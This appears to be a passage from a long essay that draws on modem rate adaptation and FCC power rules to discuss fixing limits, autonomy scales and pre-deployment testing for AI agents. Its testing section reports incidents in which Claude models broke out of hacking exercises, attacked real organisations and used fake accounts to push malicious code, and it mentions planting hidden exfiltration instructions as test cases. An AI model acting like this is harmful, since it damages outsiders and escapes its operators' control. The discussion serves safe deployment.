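| Sridhar and colleagues | Two bad spells of at least 2 seconds within 10 seconds | Good readings for 90% of 10 minutes |

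Sridhar's modem reacts fastest because it combines two of the earlier steps. After the second bad spell, it starts a complete retrain, in which both modems reset their receivers, measure the line again and choose a rate that suits it. If the trouble has already passed, they may return to the same rate.

To decide whether a moment counts as bad, the modem keeps a total that gradually forgets old evidence:

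yₙ = xₙ + α yₙ₋₁

Here xₙ is 1 if the two decisions about the latest symbol differ and 0 if they agree, and α is slightly less than 1. The inventors recommend values of α that give the total a memory of 100 to 250 ms, which is 240 to 600 symbols at V.32's 2,400 symbols a second. When α is 239/240, a disagreement adds 1 to the total, and that contribution shrinks to about 0.37 after another 240 symbols. A steady rate of one disagreement in every 100 symbols would keep the total near 2.4. The modem signals trouble whenever the total rises above a threshold, so a single click on the line has little effect, but a cluster of errors triggers the signal within a fraction of a second.

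O'Connor and his co-inventors wanted the period for speeding up to be long enough that brief disturbances would have little effect, but much shorter than the hours, days or weeks over which a leased line typically changes. Qureshi's team let the operator choose between a quicker and a slower setting because every rate change interrupts the data. A user for whom interruptions are a problem may prefer to stay at a lower rate for longer.

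### Why speeding up needs consent

Either Codex modem can lower the rate alone, but both must agree to raise it. Both directions of the call use the same rate, and each modem can measure only the signal it receives. Too many errors at one modem are enough to show that the rate is too high, but a clean signal there doesn't show whether the other direction could support a higher rate.

Each training signal the modems exchange contains the actual rate and a desired rate, which is the highest the sending modem could currently use, up to one step above the actual rate. Suppose modems A and B are running at 14,400 bit/s when noise rises on the signal A receives. A sends a training signal with 12,000 as both the actual and the desired rate. B has to drop to 12,000 too, but its reply gives 12,000 as the actual rate and 14,400 as the desired one. The inventors call this a preauthorization. A stores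 it, and when the signal A receives has been good for long enough, A can move both modems back to 14,400 without further authorization from B.

If B's signal improves while A's is still noisy, B can only record that it is ready for a higher rate. A raises the rate later, when its own signal is good enough. The rate goes up one step at a time, and each new rate has to hold for at least 8 or 15 minutes before the next increase.

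Stored consent can go out of date because B's signal may worsen after B agrees. B could then force the rate down again, but only after another period of errors. The same problem would arise if a manager approved a higher autonomy level for an AI agent months before the agent began to use it.

O'Connor and colleagues criticised the Codex 2660 because it let one modem command a higher speed without the other's agreement. If noise damaged the command, they wrote, the two modems could end up at different speeds. Racal competed with Codex, but the problem is real for any system in which both ends must change together. Racal's modems confirm a speed increase twice. One modem requests the increase, the other signals agreement, and the first goes silent to show that it received the agreement. The second modem then sends a training signal at the new speed, and the first sends one back. If the agreement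 or the training signal doesn't arrive in time, the first modem abandons the attempt. Reductions in speed are not negotiable.

The two modems must agree to a rate change because both directions share one rate. Qureshi's patent also describes a version in which the two directions run at different rates. In that version, each receiver can order the other modem to send faster or slower without its agreement, because the receiver has all the relevant evidence about its own direction.

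### Oscillation and repeated requests

When a modem slows down because of errors, the errors soon almost stop. In the worked example, 28,800 bit/s produces about 14 wrong bits a second and 24,000 bit/s produces one every nine minutes, on the same line with the same noise. Under a simple rule that raised the rate whenever errors were rare, the modem would go back to 28,800 bit/s, get errors again, and keep switching between the two rates.

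A modem can lose more data by switching rates than it gains from the higher rate. On a clean line, 28,800 bits per second delivers 9% more data than 26,400. Suppose a modem alternates between the two rates every minute and loses five seconds to a retrain at every change. Even with no errors at either rate, it would gain about 4.5% on average from the higher rate and lose about 8% to the retrains.

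Hysteresis prevents this by requiring stronger evidence to raise the rate than to lower it. O'Connor and his co-inventors set both requirements as numbers of bad blocks (fixed-size batches of data) in every 1,000. Depending on the user's settings, their modem asks for a higher rate only if it expects either 0 or 5 bad blocks in 1,000 at that rate, and it retrains at either 30 or 500. Repeated retrains then lower the rate.

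If the settings are 5 and 30 and a line would produce 15 bad blocks in 1,000 at 16,800 bit/s, a modem already at 16,800 would stay there, because 15 is below 30. A modem at 14,400 would also stay at its rate, because 15 is above 5. The rate therefore depends on both the line's present quality and the rate the modem was already using. This keeps the rate stable, but the second modem runs slower than it could.

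The wide range of settings shows how much the best one depends on the user. If each bad block has to be repeated once, a 16,800 bit/s connection is no faster than an error-free 14,400 bit/s one when about 143 blocks in 1,000 are bad. A modem set to 30 reacts well before that point, while one set to 500 reacts long after it. The higher setting mainly suits users who mind interruptions more than slow data.

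Hysteresis does not help when only one of the two modems has a good signal. That modem could request a higher rate every ten minutes, be refused, and interrupt the data with a retrain each time. Sridhar and his co-inventors call this "wasteful contention" and prevent it with a fall forward flag, a stored value that shows whether a modem may request a higher rate.

Each modem has a flag that determines whether it may request a higher rate, and the two flags can never both be true. After start-up, the calling modem's flag is normally true and the answering modem's is false. If the calling modem requests a higher rate and the answering modem accepts it, both recalculate their flags for the next step. If the answering modem replies with a lower rate than the one requested, the calling modem's flag becomes false and it stops making requests, even if its own signal is clean. The answering modem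 was limiting the rate, so its flag becomes true and it makes the next request when its own signal improves.

Racal's design reaches a similar result with a master and a slave. On links without a side channel, the modem that last demanded a lower rate becomes the master, and only the master may request a higher one. If the slave refuses, they exchange roles. On links with a slow side channel, the central site's modem is always the master and sends its request over that channel. The other modem refuses by not replying. The master then repeats the request once after 30 seconds and, if that also fails, waits between 8 minutes and 2 hours before trying again. Failed attempts never interrupt the user's data.

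These arrangements depend on both modems keeping track of which one currently controls rate increases. O'Connor and his co-inventors warned that, in earlier designs, a power failure could leave neither modem in control, so the pair stayed below the best available speed. The same could happen if a modem's partner came from another manufacturer and never requested an increase.

The V.32bis standard warns that when a modem does not accept a rate, either the line may not support it or someone may have disabled it in the modem's settings. Trying again later makes sense if the line is the cause, but no improvement in the line will help if the rate is disabled. With Sridhar's flag, the refused modem does not repeat its request in either case, so the cause does not matter. Someone who declines to raise an AI agent's autonomy level should record the reason, because good results can resolve a doubt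 about reliability but should not override an outer limit.

### Rates and dropped calls in ordinary use

Published measurements of how modems behaved on ordinary calls are scarce. The evidence is mostly support advice and small tests, which report connection speeds more often than rate changes during a call. U.S. Robotics described speeds of 21,600 to 26,400 bit/s as common, which is 75% to 92% of the 28,800 it advertised. Later modems sold as "56K" could not receive at 56,000 bit/s in the United States even on an ideal line, because federal limits on signal power held them to about 53,000.

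Manufacturers worked hard to make modems connect, even at a low speed. USRobotics says its Courier modem tries seven standards in turn, from V.92 down to Bell 103, which runs at 300 bit/s. The speed displayed at the start of a call did not show how often the modem later changed rate or repeated frames.

Designers deliberately made modems drop some calls. *High speed modem* describes a modem that hangs up if it has to repeat a frame too many times at its lowest rate. Some modems also let their owners set a minimum rate, and ended the call if the other modem tried to go below it. Raising the minimum to avoid slow calls would cause more dropped calls. Without counts of slow and dropped calls, the patents and manuals are better evidence of what the designers intended than of how well the designs worked.

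### Rate adaptation in DSL

Digital subscriber line (DSL), which replaced dial-up for many households, adapts its rate in smaller steps. It sends data over a home's telephone wire at frequencies above those used for speech. ADSL, a common form, divides this band into as many as 256 narrow channels, each with its own tone. At start-up, the modems measure the signal-to-noise ratio of every tone, then put up to 15 bits per symbol on the clean tones and few or none on the noisy ones.

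The idea is older than DSL. O'Connor and colleagues describe a dial-up modem, patented by Baran, that divided the telephone band into 64 channels and dropped the most impaired ones. They objected that it measured the line only during initial training, so it could not benefit if the line later improved.

DSL modems continue to measure each tone while they carry data. If interference damages one tone, the receiver can signal the sender to move some of its bits to tones with margin to spare. This process, called bit swapping, leaves the total rate unchanged. Dial-up modems could not do this because their single carrier used the whole band, so noise in one part of it affected every symbol.

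ADSL2, a 2002 standard, added an optional procedure called seamless rate adaptation, which changes the total rate without a retrain. The network operator sets a target margin, an upper and a lower threshold, and how long the margin must stay beyond a threshold before the modem acts. With a target of 6 dB and thresholds of 9 and 3 dB, the modems add one bit to each tone if the margin stays at 9 dB for long enough. Each added bit uses up about 3 dB, which brings the margin back to 6 dB. If the margin falls to 3 dB, they remove one bit from each tone and the margin rises to 6 dB again. After either change the margin is 3 dB from both thresholds, so a small fluctuation cannot reverse the change. On a line with 200 tones in use and 4,000 symbols a second, one bit per tone changes the rate by 800,000 bit/s.

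Many operators also add a slower form of control. Their software counts the errors and retrains on each line over hours or days, and raises the target margin or caps the rate if there are too many. Raising the target from 6 to 9 dB would reduce the rate of the line in the example by another 800,000 bit/s, but the connection would be interrupted less often. Because the software tracks the line for longer, it can account for a fault that returns every evening, while the modems respond to current conditions.

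Seamless adaptation works best when noise changes gradually. If a neighbour's equipment suddenly switches on, errors may prevent the modems from exchanging the messages that would lower the rate, so the connection fails and has to restart. VDSL2, a faster form of DSL, later gained an emergency procedure for this case called Save Our Showtime ("showtime" is the engineers' name for normal data transfer). It uses a short, robust request to remove bits from whole groups of tones at once. The modems can then use the ordinary procedure to recover whatever speed the line still supports.

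## Which limits to fix before an AI system is deployed

Modems never negotiated the limits on their adjustments. Two V.34 modems had to choose one of the 14 rates in the standard. National regulations capped their signal power and, in some countries, forbade the highest symbol rate.

V.34's messages indicate what a modem can do separately from what it is allowed to do. One bit in INFO0 shows whether the modem supports 3,429 symbols a second, and another shows whether it is barred from transmitting at that rate. According to the ITU, the ban applies only to the transmitter, so a modem in a country that forbade 3,429 could still receive at that rate from a modem abroad.

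During start-up, each modem can ask the other to reduce its signal power by up to 7 dB and can report how much further reduction it could tolerate, but the modems have no message for requesting an increase.

### The power rule behind the 56K modem

Modems sold as "56K" ran into one of these limits. On a good line, the main source of noise for a V.34 modem was rounding, which occurred when the telephone company converted the modem's signal into numbers. *An Equalizer Design Technique for the PCM Modem* (Ayanoglu, Dagdeviren and colleagues, 1998) put the resulting limit at about 36,000 bit/s. By then many internet providers had digital connections to the telephone network, so their modems could send numbers directly. At the customer's exchange, a decoder turned each eight-bit number into one of 256 voltages. The customer's modem identified the voltage and so recovered the number without rounding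 error. With 8,000 numbers a second and seven usable bits in each, the top speed was 56,000 bit/s.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited signal power to −12 dBm (about 0.06 milliwatts), averaged over any three seconds, according to its *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1998). Larger voltages carry more power, so a provider's modem had to avoid the numbers that produced the largest voltages. That left fewer numbers to choose from, so each one carried fewer bits. The FCC put the resulting top speed at 53 or 54 kbit/s.

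The more exact figure of 53.3 kbit/s comes from the manufacturers. U.S. Robotics' *Physical Features* lists 22 download rates from 28,000 to 56,000 bit/s, in steps of about 1,333, with 53,333 two steps below the top. The FCC rule limited only power, but U.S. Robotics told customers in a manual that FCC regulations limited downloads to that speed. MegaZone (1998), in *56k modems/frame/ptp revisited*, complained that people kept mistaking the rule for a speed limit. He had worked for a maker of modem equipment, and he traced the figure to U.S. Robotics' first 56K design, which could go no faster within the permitted power. He wrote that users of a rival design regularly reported 54,000 bit/s, and that some users of the later V.90 standard reported about 54,600. His evidence is second-hand, but it fits the FCC's own estimate.

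Because the rule applied to power, an engineer who found a way to send more data with the same power could use it without asking anyone. Operators of AI systems should likewise limit whatever causes the harm. If a company worries that an agent will send customers wrong information, it should limit the messages the agent may send rather than the hours it may work.

The rule made little difference to most customers' speeds. A speed of 53,333 bit/s is less than 5% below 56,000, and most lines couldn't carry even that. Electronic Design's *Testing 56k Modems* (1998) gives typical speeds of 30,000 to 48,000 bit/s, and Microsoft's *Attaining fast speeds with a 56 Kbps modem* gives 40,000 to 50,000. More power might have raised some of those speeds too, since a stronger signal is easier to distinguish from noise, but the FCC expected only moderate improvements.

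### Why modems could not find the power limit in use

Telephone wires run side by side in bundles, and a strong signal on one pair leaks into the others. A neighbour may hear this crosstalk as noise or as someone else's conversation. The FCC counted worse service for people outside the call, who had no modem in the negotiation, as harm to the network.

Suppose two neighbouring lines each have a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, and half the noise on each is crosstalk from the other. If the first user's modems quadruple their power, their ratio rises to 36 dB. With 3,200 Hz of bandwidth, Shannon's formula gives an increase in the limit on their data rate from 31,900 to 38,300 bit/s. The neighbour's ratio falls to 26 dB and the neighbour's limit to 27,700 bit/s, but every measurement the first user's modems can make supports the increase in power.

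The neighbour's modems could respond by quadrupling their own power. Both lines would then have a ratio of 32 dB, so each user would gain 2 dB rather than 6. Anyone in the same bundle who used the telephone only for talking would get more noise. Measuring the first line more carefully would not prevent this, because the damage would be on other lines.

### A test for fixing a limit in advance

An operator should fix a limit before deployment if exceeding it once would be unacceptable, if the harm would fall on outsiders, or if errors would appear too late to act on. Any one of these conditions is enough, because each undermines a different part of the modem's method.

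A system that discovers a limit during use does so by exceeding it. A modem can resend the data it garbles, but a company that let an agent find its limits on the customer database might lose the database. Whether a limit can apply to an average also depends on the harm from exceeding it. The FCC's three-second average let a signal briefly exceed −12 dBm, which was reasonable because brief crosstalk does little damage. An average wouldn't work for deletions, because an agent can delete nothing for 364 days and still destroy everything the next day.

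Harm to outsiders may never appear in the operator's records. An agent that writes sales emails might bring in more orders every week while misleading people who don't buy. If the company judges the agent by orders, it will see good results and give the agent more freedom, just as the first pair of modems would have raised their power.

The damage from late discovery can be estimated:

errors before discovery = actions per day × share that go wrong × days until errors show

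Suppose an agent handles 200 invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and the accounts department finds each error 30 days later. About 60 invoices will be wrong before anyone knows of the first. If the company can correct at most ten, it should cap the agent at 33 invoices a day. The company doesn't know the error rate before deployment, so it has to assume a pessimistic one. If it assumes 5%, the cap falls to six invoices a day.

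The table applies the test to the agent that repairs software.

| Permission | A serious error | Who bears the harm | When the error shows | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a separate copy of the code | A bad change that a reviewer throws away | The company | In tests or at review | Experience in use |
| Delete records from the live database | Permanent loss of data | The company and its customers | Perhaps at once, but too late | Fixed in advance |
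| Email customers | Private data goes to the wrong person | Customers | Only if somebody complains | Fixed in advance |
| Change how the product calculates tax | Months of wrong bills | The company and its customers | At the next audit | Fixed in advance |
| Change its own permissions | Every other limit fails | Anyone | Perhaps never | Fixed in advance |

A limit fixed in advance can restrict an action without banning it. The FCC allowed modems some power, and a company could let its agent send ten emails a day from approved templates. An operator can also change the answer in the table by changing the conditions in which the agent works. If the company holds each deletion for a week and has checked that it can restore the records, a mistaken deletion is no longer permanent. The company could then use experience from deployment to decide how many deletions the agent may request without approval.

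The last row needs particular care because it concerns authority over the limits themselves. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) distinguishes carrying out a decision from having the authority to change how the system makes it, which he calls revision authority. His scale runs from systems that adjust their own settings, to those that rewrite their own code, to those that redesign themselves. At every level, people still decide the system's purpose and what counts as correct. By that reasoning, an agent that can edit the file containing its permissions has authority over its outer limit, even if the file currently allows it very little. The operator therefore has to prevent the agent from changing that file or the program that enforces it.

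### Building a scale of autonomy below the limit

An operator needs a series of autonomy levels below the outer limit in order to raise or lower the system's autonomy. Modems had a natural series in their data rates, because at a given symbol rate, any line that carries 24,000 bit/s will carry 21,600 with fewer errors. Slowing down was therefore always safer, and success at one rate was good evidence that every slower rate would work.

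An agent's permissions cannot be ranked on a single scale like this. Suppose one agent can read customer records but send nothing, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither is clearly riskier, but an agent with both permissions can leak the records, which neither could do alone. Five separate permissions give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A scale that starts with no permissions and adds one at a time includes only six of those combinations, and the permissions can be added in 120 orders.

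Adding a permission does not always increase risk. An agent allowed to run a project's tests may make fewer mistakes because it can check its work. Requiring more approvals can also help less than expected. Anthropic found that its testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Published scales of autonomy deal with this problem in different ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, keeps the model, its tools and its setting fixed and varies only the user's role. From the lowest level of autonomy to the highest, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any moment, while a consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over or edit the work directly. The levels form a single order because each step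 leaves the user less involved.

An agent's autonomy level alone gives little idea of how much damage the agent could do. An agent with only a calculator that runs all day unsupervised would rank near the top. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also allows the user to be another AI system, so having an approver does not guarantee that a person checks anything. The scale works best for describing supervision, after the operator has set the agent's permissions separately.

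The levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, make a similar separation. They run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive wherever a person could. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. At level 3 it does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when asked. At level 4 it still drives only in certain conditions, but doesn't rely on a driver to take over. Alongside the level, the maker specifies an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day.

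The level and the domain can vary independently, so the level alone is not a reliable measure of risk. A level 4 shuttle might carry passengers around one campus at 20 km/h, while a level 2 car might travel on any motorway at 120 km/h. The shuttle has more autonomy, but a mistake by the car could easily be worse. A higher level can even remove a danger, because a level 4 system does not rely on a person who may not be paying attention to take back control.

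For AI agents, the operational design domain corresponds to the conditions in the operating envelope. An operator might approve an agent to work on two code repositories during working hours, while an engineer is on call. Good results in those conditions would not justify letting it work on a third repository overnight, even at the same autonomy level.

A proposal for agents that run computer networks ties permissions and checks to each level. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, define level *k* as

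Aₖ = (read toolsₖ, write toolsₖ, gatesₖ)

Read tools let the agent look things up, and write tools let it change something. Gates are checks that the agent cannot bypass, such as a policy check or a person's approval. Each level also has requirements for evidence, a budget for the agent's actions, duties to undo failed changes, and records for audit. For example, suppose a service becomes slow after a software update. The agent can search recent changes and suggest a remedy, but any change it makes must pass the gates. The change then goes to a small part of the system first, with conditions that trigger its reversal.

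Under this definition, if a higher level includes all the tools of the level below and adds no gates, the worst damage it allows is at least as great. But Bilal and colleagues call for stronger gates as the tools become more powerful. Whether risk rises from one level to the next then depends on how well the new gates work. Their survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act without waiting for a person, where it would be most useful.

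An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by keeping the scale simple. The agent that repairs software might have four levels:

1. It reads the code and suggests changes.
2. It also edits a separate copy of the code, and a person reviews each change before it goes live.
3. Its changes to documentation go live after automatic checks, and a person still reviews everything else first.
4. Its changes go live anywhere the outer limits allow, after the same checks, and a person reviews a sample afterwards.

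Each level allows everything the previous one did, so a move down always reduces the damage the agent could do without a person noticing. Levels 3 and 4 use the same automatic checks, which makes experience at one more informative about the other. That experience is still only partial evidence, because an agent that writes good documentation may not be able to repair a payment system. If the agent also answers customers' questions, that work needs a separate scale, because a combined one would give the agent more freedom with customers when it succeeded with code.

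### Limits that AI developers set

AI developers fix some limits before any operator receives a model. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards in place before deploying such a model. For a higher tier, called Critical, it also required safeguards during development.

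A threshold can also apply before anyone has observed the capability. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and it applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Modems didn't need such forecasts, because waiting for errors delayed them by only a few seconds.

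Developers also set different limits for different users. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Permission to use the model's abilities therefore depends partly on who the customer is. V.34 made a similar distinction with two bits for the rate of 3,429 symbols a second, one for whether a modem supported the rate and one for whether it was allowed to use it.

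This kind of limit would be hard to discover through use, because someone who got help with a cyberattack would have no reason to report the failure, and the harm would fall on people who had never used the model. But the limit does little to settle how much an agent may do alone in a particular company. A model that refuses to write malicious software might still delete the wrong folder, so an operator also needs its own outer limits.

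Modem regulation also shows one way to divide the work of writing and checking such limits. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2002) kept the agency's general ban on equipment that harmed the telephone network and its power to enforce that ban. It left the detailed technical limits to industry bodies and let manufacturers test their own equipment and declare that it complied. An association of independent laboratories objected, reporting that between 22% and 50% of products had failed a volume-control test when manufacturers first submitted them. The FCC was not persuaded, partly because manufacturers had to correct any failure before selling the product.

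The modem manufacturers could test their own products, but they did not decide alone what counted as harm. An AI developer that writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results has more discretion than they had. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party issue certificates of autonomy, which would give part of that judgement to someone outside the developer. A certificate would still have to specify the tools and conditions it covered, for the same reasons that a level number alone is not enough.

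### When fixed limits are wrong

The main objection to fixing limits in advance is that whoever sets them knows little about the places where they will apply. A single limit may be too strict in one company and too loose in another. The FCC's power rule was open to this criticism because it applied the same −12 dBm limit whether or not anyone nearby would have noticed a stronger signal. The figure came from standard industry practice in 1975 and was partly meant to protect older equipment that carried many calls together, where one loud signal could distort the rest. By 1998 telephone companies had largely replaced that equipment.

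The FCC therefore proposed raising the limit to −6 dBm, about four times the power. It thought the change was unlikely to cause harm, but it asked for evidence about several kinds of crosstalk and about the effect on DSL, which was then new. The limit had become too strict for one purpose, but it might have been serving another that nobody had considered in 1975. In 2002 the FCC closed the case without changing the rule and left the question to industry. The review had taken three and a half years, and AI systems can change greatly in that time.

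Limits also varied between countries for the same equipment. V.92, the successor to V.90, used a wider band of frequencies to send data from the customer faster. The ITU's *V.92 Spectrum Usage* acknowledged that the wider band was within the limits in some countries but might slightly exceed them in others. An AI developer whose model is used by thousands of companies faces far more variety and cannot inspect each company.

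These problems are a good reason to fix few limits before deployment and set the rest from experience in use. They are also a reason to record why each limit exists. The FCC could reconsider its rule because it knew which equipment the rule had protected. If an operator writes down that an agent may not delete records because there is no tested backup, a later manager can tell that a tested backup might justify lifting the limit.

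Sometimes better measurement can replace a fixed limit. Vectoring, a later DSL technique, measures the crosstalk between lines served by the same equipment and cancels much of it, so the adjustment accounts for the neighbours' reception. An operator could similarly survey the people who receive an agent's emails, including those who never reply. This would reveal harm to outsiders, but it would not help with errors that are irreversible or appear too late.

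Reviewers should expect most complaints about a limit to come from the people it restricts rather than the people it protects. A customer with a 56K modem could read on the box that a federal rule was slowing it down, but a neighbour with a noisy line could not tell that someone else's modem was the cause. Similarly, staff who use an AI agent will notice when it is not allowed to do a task, while people harmed by an overly loose limit may not know that the agent was involved.

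## Testing an AI system in its setting before giving it autonomy

After an operator has fixed the outer limits and built a scale of autonomy levels within them, it has to decide where on that scale the system starts. A modem set its starting rate by sending known tones over the actual line and measuring what arrived. Similarly, the operator can choose tasks from the setting where the AI system will work, have the system do them where mistakes cause no harm, score the results, and pick a starting level somewhat below the highest one the scores support.

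### Choosing, containing and scoring the tasks

The test tasks should come from the operator's records. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that any safety claim depends on the conditions in which the system will operate. A car built for Europe may misread a Chinese traffic sign because such signs are outside the conditions it was designed for. It may also misread a rare European sign because its developers had too few pictures of it.

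A random sample of past tasks can leave the second kind of gap. If one customer request in 1,000 concerns an account holder who has died, a sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of containing none. Hodge and colleagues add that some cases are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. The operator should therefore draw most tasks at random, add some difficult ones, and report the two sets of results separately. The added tasks can be harder than normal work, just as a V.34 modem's L1 signal was louder than normal data.

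Unlike a modem's test tones, an AI agent's test tasks may cause harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes.

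A test environment can have internet access even when the model's instructions say it doesn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic found the fourth case late because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access.

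Before the test starts, an operator should try to break out of its own test environment. It can give the agent a copy of the database, a mail server that delivers nothing, and passwords that work only on the copy, then have an engineer try to reach an outside address from the same environment. For laboratories where AI directs the equipment, *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes simulating each action on a model of the equipment and carrying it out only if the result stays within safety limits. This prevents only the accidents that the simulation can represent, so if the simulated oven never overheats, the check would allow a dangerous temperature.

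The operator needs to write down what counts as a failure, and which failures are serious, before anyone sees the results. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the operator should include some work with known errors and count how many of those errors the reviewers find. If possible, reviewers should not know whether a person or the agent did each piece of work.

### Replay, shadow operation, seeded tasks and limited release

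An operator can run these tasks in four main ways, which detect different failures.

| Method | Detects well | Tends to miss | Harm from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying past cases | Common mistakes, in large numbers | How people and systems respond to the agent | None, if contained |
| Shadow operation | Mistakes on current cases, including unexpected ones | The consequences of the agent's own actions | Little, if people decide for themselves |
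| Seeded test tasks | Failures on rare or dangerous cases | How often such cases arise in normal work | None, if contained |
| Limited first release | Consequences and customers' reactions | Rare failures and slow harm | Real, but on a small scale |

Replaying old cases is the fastest way to test an agent. A company could run last year's 12,000 invoices through an agent overnight and compare its decisions with the ones its accountants made. This works well when each case needs a single decision, but in a long exchange the record stops being useful as soon as the agent does something different. If the agent asks a customer a question that the original employee never asked, nobody knows what the customer would have replied. Old cases may also appear in the model's training data, especially if they come from a public code repository, and the agent will then do better on them than on new work.

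In shadow operation, the system receives live cases and proposes what to do, but employees do the work. Because the cases are live, they include recent changes, such as a new supplier or a revised form. The main measurement is how often the system and the employee disagree, and someone then has to determine who was right. Suppose the system gets 1% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, the employee gets 2% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 3% of cases, and the system will be right in about two-thirds of those. An operator that counted every disagreement as the system's error would overestimate its error rate by a factor of about three. If the system and the employee tend to make the same mistakes, comparing their decisions will miss those mistakes.

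The employee should record a decision before seeing the agent's proposal. Otherwise the employee may copy the proposal, which would inflate the agreement rate. Shadow operation saves no labour while it lasts, and it can test the agent only as fast as work arrives. Like replay, it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent's choices had been carried out.

Seeded tasks are cases that the operator invents and knows the correct answers to. One might be an invoice from a regular supplier with a changed bank account number, or a document with a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. Seeded tasks are most useful for rare cases. If one invoice in 1,000 has such a change, a company that handles 50 invoices a day will see one about every 20 days and would need more than 16 years to see 300, but it can write 300 in a week. However, the failure rate on invented cases is not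 the failure rate in ordinary work, and a model is most likely to recognise invented cases as tests.

In a limited first release, the agent acts for real on a small share of the work. Of the four methods, only this one shows what happens after the agent acts, such as a customer misunderstanding its email or another department's software rejecting its files. Errors also cause real harm, so the method is suitable only when the operator can find and correct them. A release of 20 tasks a day for ten days would produce only about two failures if the failure rate were 1%. Staff who volunteer to go first may also be more patient and better at spotting mistakes than those who come later.

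A sensible order is replay and seeded tasks first, then shadow operation, then a limited release. Shadow operation takes up people's time, and an agent that fails a replay doesn't need to go on to it.

### How many clean tasks are enough

Suppose an agent completes *n* test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

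upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Less than a day |
| 300 | Just under 1% | 6 days |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 60 days |
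| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 600 days |

A run of 300 tasks without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, while a claim of below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such tasks. A modem running at 28,800 bit/s takes about 10 seconds to receive the 300,000 bits needed to bound its error rate at 1 in 100,000, if errors are independent. This difference in speed is one of the weakest points of the comparison between modems and AI systems. A modem could measure its line again on every call, but an AI model would probably be replaced before a 600-day test finished. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 that November.

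A test of 300 tasks is also hard to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The operator can plan a larger test that allows some failures. At most one failure in 473 tasks, or at most two in 628, also supports a failure rate below 1%. The operator must choose the plan beforehand. If the operator intends to stop at 300 tasks but continues to 473 whenever there is one failure, an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

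The formula assumes that each task provides separate evidence. If the 300 tasks are 30 groups of ten nearly identical ones, and the agent either passes or fails a whole group, the test amounts to only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%. A long test on one type of form has this problem.

An overall bound can also hide a high failure rate on one type of task. If only ten of the 300 tasks involve refunds, ten refunds without a failure support a bound of only 26% on the refund failure rate. An operator that needs a 1% bound for refunds has to test about 300 of them.

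Errors that reviewers miss also weaken the bound. If reviewers find 70% of failures, the bound becomes roughly 3/(0.7*n), so 300 apparently clean tasks support only a bound of 1.4%. The people in Anthropic's study of approval prompts stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught failures at that rate, the same test would support only a bound of 7.3%.

### Why benchmarks and self-assessment do not replace the test

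Despite these costs, an operator has reason not to rely on the developer's benchmark scores instead. Deng and colleagues found differences between repositories, and automated scoring can miss faults in the work. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was fit to merge without further work. Common faults included missing tests and poor code quality.

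METR then asked project maintainers to review code that had passed the tests in a popular benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. The agents in both studies are now old, and unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments. The benchmark scores may well have ranked the agents correctly, so they can help an operator choose which model to try. But the operator has to run its own test to find out what share of the model's work its staff would accept.

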